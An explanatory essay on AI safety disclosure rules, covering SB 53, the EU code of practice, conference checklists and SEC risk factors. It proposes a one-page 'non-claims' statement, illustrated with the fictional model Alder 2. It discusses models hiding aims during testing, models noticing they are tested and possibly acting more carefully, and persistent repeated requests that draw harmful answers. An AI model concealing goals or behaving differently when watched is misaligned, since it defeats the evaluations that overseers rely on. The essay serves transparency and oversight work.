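California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The Act does not require the developer to state what those assessments leave unresolved. But it forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

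This ban gives developers an indirect reason to write non-claims. The statement "Our tests found no catastrophic capability" can be true but misleading, for example if the developer knows that a fault in the harness stopped the model from using its tools. Disclosing the fault and its consequence makes the statement less likely to mislead. However, the ban covers only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An overclaim about how a chatbot responds to suicidal users would usually fall outside the ban.

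The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security is more specific than SB 53 about what a report must contain. Developers who sign the code must explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their assessment, such as poor elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, reproducibility and external validity, which means that test results carry over to real conditions.

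A developer that did all this would have most of the material for good non-claims, but the code does not require it to write them. The public may not see the material, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk.

### Rules that presuppose more than tests can show

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that rules like these call for assurances that current tests cannot provide. A model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model without that aim, so behavioural tests cannot establish that hidden aims are absent, however many prompts the evaluator sends. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence for claims that are easier to verify, such as that a model has some capability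 or that its bias stays within stated bounds.

One paper assesses 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments from 2019 to early 2026. It judges how much access to a model each instrument's accepted evidence implies, and compares this with the access outside evaluators normally get. Green means an outsider could routinely check the claims, amber means an outsider could partly check them under special arrangements, and red means the necessary access does not exist at scale. The full table has 16 amber entries, three red ones, one that is part green and part amber, and one with no code. The red entries are the EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The part-green entry is Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit that mostly covers properties with agreed measures, such as robustness to specified inputs.

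Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of their 21 coded entries against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the others. They refer to four red entries, but their table has three, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice. They also wrongly describe SB 53 as having no civil penalties.

The red code for SB 53 is doubtful for another reason. South Korea's AI law has the same access code (testing plus document review), but Seth and Sankarapu rate it amber. They rate SB 53 red because they believe its risk reports presuppose that developers can show the absence of hidden objectives. The Act requires developers only to publish what they assessed and what they found. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer can comply with it while the verification gap remains, and that many regulators deliberately ask for a sound process because proof is unattainable.

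Their point about hidden aims does not depend on the coding, and it leads them to propose putting something like a non-claim in law. Legal texts would state what behavioural tests can establish and set different standards for claims about narrow abilities and claims that a hidden property is absent. Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to examine models internally. In their proposed pilot, a developer would support a specific claim with three kinds of internal evidence, including evidence from a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. If outsiders could not reproduce such evidence, Seth and Sankarapu think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

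The paper also lists findings that would change its conclusion, including that existing evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without any internal evidence.

### Limitations sections and checklists at AI conferences

AI researchers have some experience of compulsory statements about limits. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to share their code. Joelle Pineau and others, who ran the programme, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half the year before to nearly three quarters. The code policy or changing expectations among researchers could explain the increase without the checklist. Only about a third of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them judge a paper.

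The current NeurIPS checklist includes a question about limitations and another about whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's scope. The organisers tell reviewers not to penalise authors for honesty about limitations, but authors may doubt that reviewers comply. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences on language processing. They found signs that authors reported more technical detail, such as training settings, after the checklist was introduced, and that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Better papers probably merit more "yes" answers, but an author who notices the pattern has a reason to answer "yes" whether or not it is true.

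Someone therefore has to check the answers. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, Alexander Goldberg and others used a language model to check the checklist answers for 234 papers whose authors had volunteered. More than 70% of the authors who replied to a survey found this useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or answers. But some complained that the feedback was inaccurate or too strict. The researchers also showed that authors could get better marks by inventing justifications.

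The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) went further and made a discussion of limitations a condition of review. In 2022 and 2023, its leading conferences began rejecting any paper without a section headed "Limitations". The section does not count towards the page limit, so it takes no space from the results. The rule has produced a great deal of text. In 2024, Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra collected the limitations sections of 4,068 papers from the ACL's archive.

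An organiser can see at a glance whether a paper has a limitations section, but must read the whole paper to judge whether that section is candid about the limitation that matters. The rule also does not cover the paper's conclusions, and most medical papers that acknowledged limitations did not temper theirs. A requirement to discuss limitations may therefore do little to reduce overclaiming unless reviewers compare the limitations with the abstract.

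### Risk factors in company filings

American company filings offer a longer record of compulsory warnings and a better way to measure whether they contain information. Since December 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. If investors learn something new from these descriptions, share prices or trading should react.

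Critics who expected boilerplate were partly right. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) examined annual reports from 1996 to 2013, when the median length roughly doubled to almost 50,000 words. Boilerplate and repetition increased, while specific detail and readability declined. The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics. Three of these, including risk factors, accounted for virtually all the growth.

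The risk factors still contained information. Campbell and others (2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, that companies emphasised the kinds of risk they faced, and that investors took the disclosures into account. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific the disclosures were by counting details such as names, places and amounts. More specific disclosures drew stronger market reactions and seemed to help analysts assess a company's risk. But some of this value may fade, because Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that markets reacted less to risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis, when companies had more reason to fear lawsuits and therefore to list every risk they could think of.

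Changes in the wording can be more informative than the wording itself. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared two decades of company filings with each company's earlier ones. Companies that changed their text later had lower share returns than those that didn't, and changes to the risk factors were among the most informative. Prices hardly moved when the filings came out, which suggests that most investors missed the changes. AI developers could spare readers this comparison by marking what is new in each system card. This would have made the April 2026 change in the wording of Anthropic's risk rating easier to notice.

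Compulsion also seems to have improved the worst disclosures. Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found that, before the 2005 rule, companies at high risk of lawsuits disclosed more risk factors, updated them more and wrote them more readably than other companies did. After the rule, the other companies caught up. In 2020 the SEC tried to reduce the clutter. A company whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages must now add a summary of at most two pages, and must put risks that could apply to any company at the end, under their own heading.

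Investors lose money if they overlook a risk, and analysts are paid to find what others miss. Few readers of a system card have such strong incentives, so they are even less likely to notice an informative sentence on page 150.

### A model statement

The statement below is for a fictional model, Alder 2, and uses the invented test of 520 requests. It would fit on one page at the front of a system card.

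| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Result | Alder 2 gave no harmful answers to 520 harmful requests, each sent once. This does not show that it resists people who keep trying. |
| System tested | Alder 2, version of 3 March, with its standard instructions. It had no tools, memory or outside filters. |
| Test | 520 requests in English, in 26 families of 20 similar requests. A judge model scored the answers, and two people then read all of them. |
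| Claim supported | When asked once, Alder 2 answers at most 1.7% of requests like these harmfully. This is a 95% upper bound. It assumes a correlation of 0.1 within families, estimated from the previous version's failures. |
| Not shown: that Alder 2 resists repeated requests | We collected one answer per request. When we sent 20 of the requests to the previous version 100 times each, 3 of them produced a harmful answer at least once. Persistent users will probably succeed more often than this test suggests. |
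| Not shown: that Alder 2 is safe when it uses tools | Customers can let Alder 2 browse the web and run software. We tested neither, and we do not know how either would change the result. |
| Not shown: that Alder 2 behaves this well outside tests | In 161 of the 520 cases, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. This may have made it more careful. |
| What would change the conclusion | We decided before the test that one harmful answer would delay release until we had added a filter. We will repeat the test if we change the model or its instructions, or if monitoring finds a harmful answer to a request of this kind. |

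The upper bound is 1.7% instead of 0.57% because of the design effect explained earlier. With families of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 requests carry about as much information as 179 independent ones. The entry on human readers also matters, because if they had checked a random 100 answers and found nothing harmful, the judge could still have missed harmful answers in nearly 3% of the sample, which is more than the bound.

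Each of the three non-claims concerns a conclusion that a customer might well draw and for which the developer has some reason to expect a different result. The statement leaves out other gaps, such as requests in languages other than English, but a developer with many customers in Brazil should include that one. The first non-claim also appears in the result line, because readers in the experiments described earlier responded most clearly to changes in headlines and conclusions.

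The third is the weakest of the three. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so the figure of 161 may be too low, and the developer has not measured whether recognising the test affected the answers. Comparing harmful answers with and without a line announcing a test, as peralice did for cheating, would make the third more informative.

### Objections to such a statement

The developer could paste the entry about tools into every system card it publishes. The entry about repeated requests is harder to reuse because it contains a result from a particular model. Requiring each reason to include at least one fact specific to the test would push developers towards the kind of detail that Hope, Hu and Lu found informative. It would also show that the entry about tools most needs a further test. This rule would not stop a developer from choosing three harmless non-claims and leaving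 out a damaging one. Only someone who knows the tests can catch that, which is a reason to let an outside evaluator choose one of the three.

Others fear endless lists of non-claims, since any test leaves countless things unproven. The FDA's practice with drug labels suggests shortening them by including a non-claim only if readers are likely to draw the conclusion it disclaims and there is some reason to doubt that conclusion. A limit of three non-claims forces the developer to decide which gaps matter most. Other gaps may matter too, so the body of the card should still contain the full list.

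Company lawyers may object that a non-claim is an admission. If Alder 2 later helps a persistent user to hurt someone, the victim's lawyer will quote the entry about repeated requests to show that the developer knew of the danger. SB 53 does not remove this risk. But the developer's internal records would probably show the same knowledge, and a court could order the developer to hand them over. Under SB 53, an unqualified statement is also riskier than a qualified one.

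Critics of the companies have the opposite worry, that non-claims will give developers legal cover. A 1995 American securities statute does give companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, if they attached "meaningful cautionary statements" to them. That protection has limits. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors in its risk factors that someone might misuse users' data, when it already knew that someone had. AI developers need a similar rule. If a developer has already seen the failure that a non-claim covers, the non-claim must disclose it. "This test does not show that Alder 2 resists repeated requests" would be misleading without adding that the model failed on 3 of the 20 requests.

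Some information would also help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites this risk and commercial sensitivity as reasons the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. The company instead gives outside evaluators access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer, who may need to know exactly how an attack worked. SB 53 allows developers to redact their reports to protect public safety or trade secrets, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns permit.

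Most non-claims can follow the same pattern. Attackers would try repeated requests even without the entry about them, and the entry does not reveal which three requests worked. But a non-claim naming a language in which the developer never tested its weapons filter would show attackers where to start. The public version could say that the filter's language coverage is incomplete, and the developer could give the list of untested languages to a government institute. Readers would then know that a gap exists but not how large it is.

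The last practical objection is delay. Writing the page should take little time, since it mostly contains facts the evaluators already have if they kept proper records. The repeated requests required 2,000 more answers, about four times as many as the main test, but software can collect and score these without much human work. Tests with tools could take weeks, but the statement only requires the developer to tell customers if it released the model without them.
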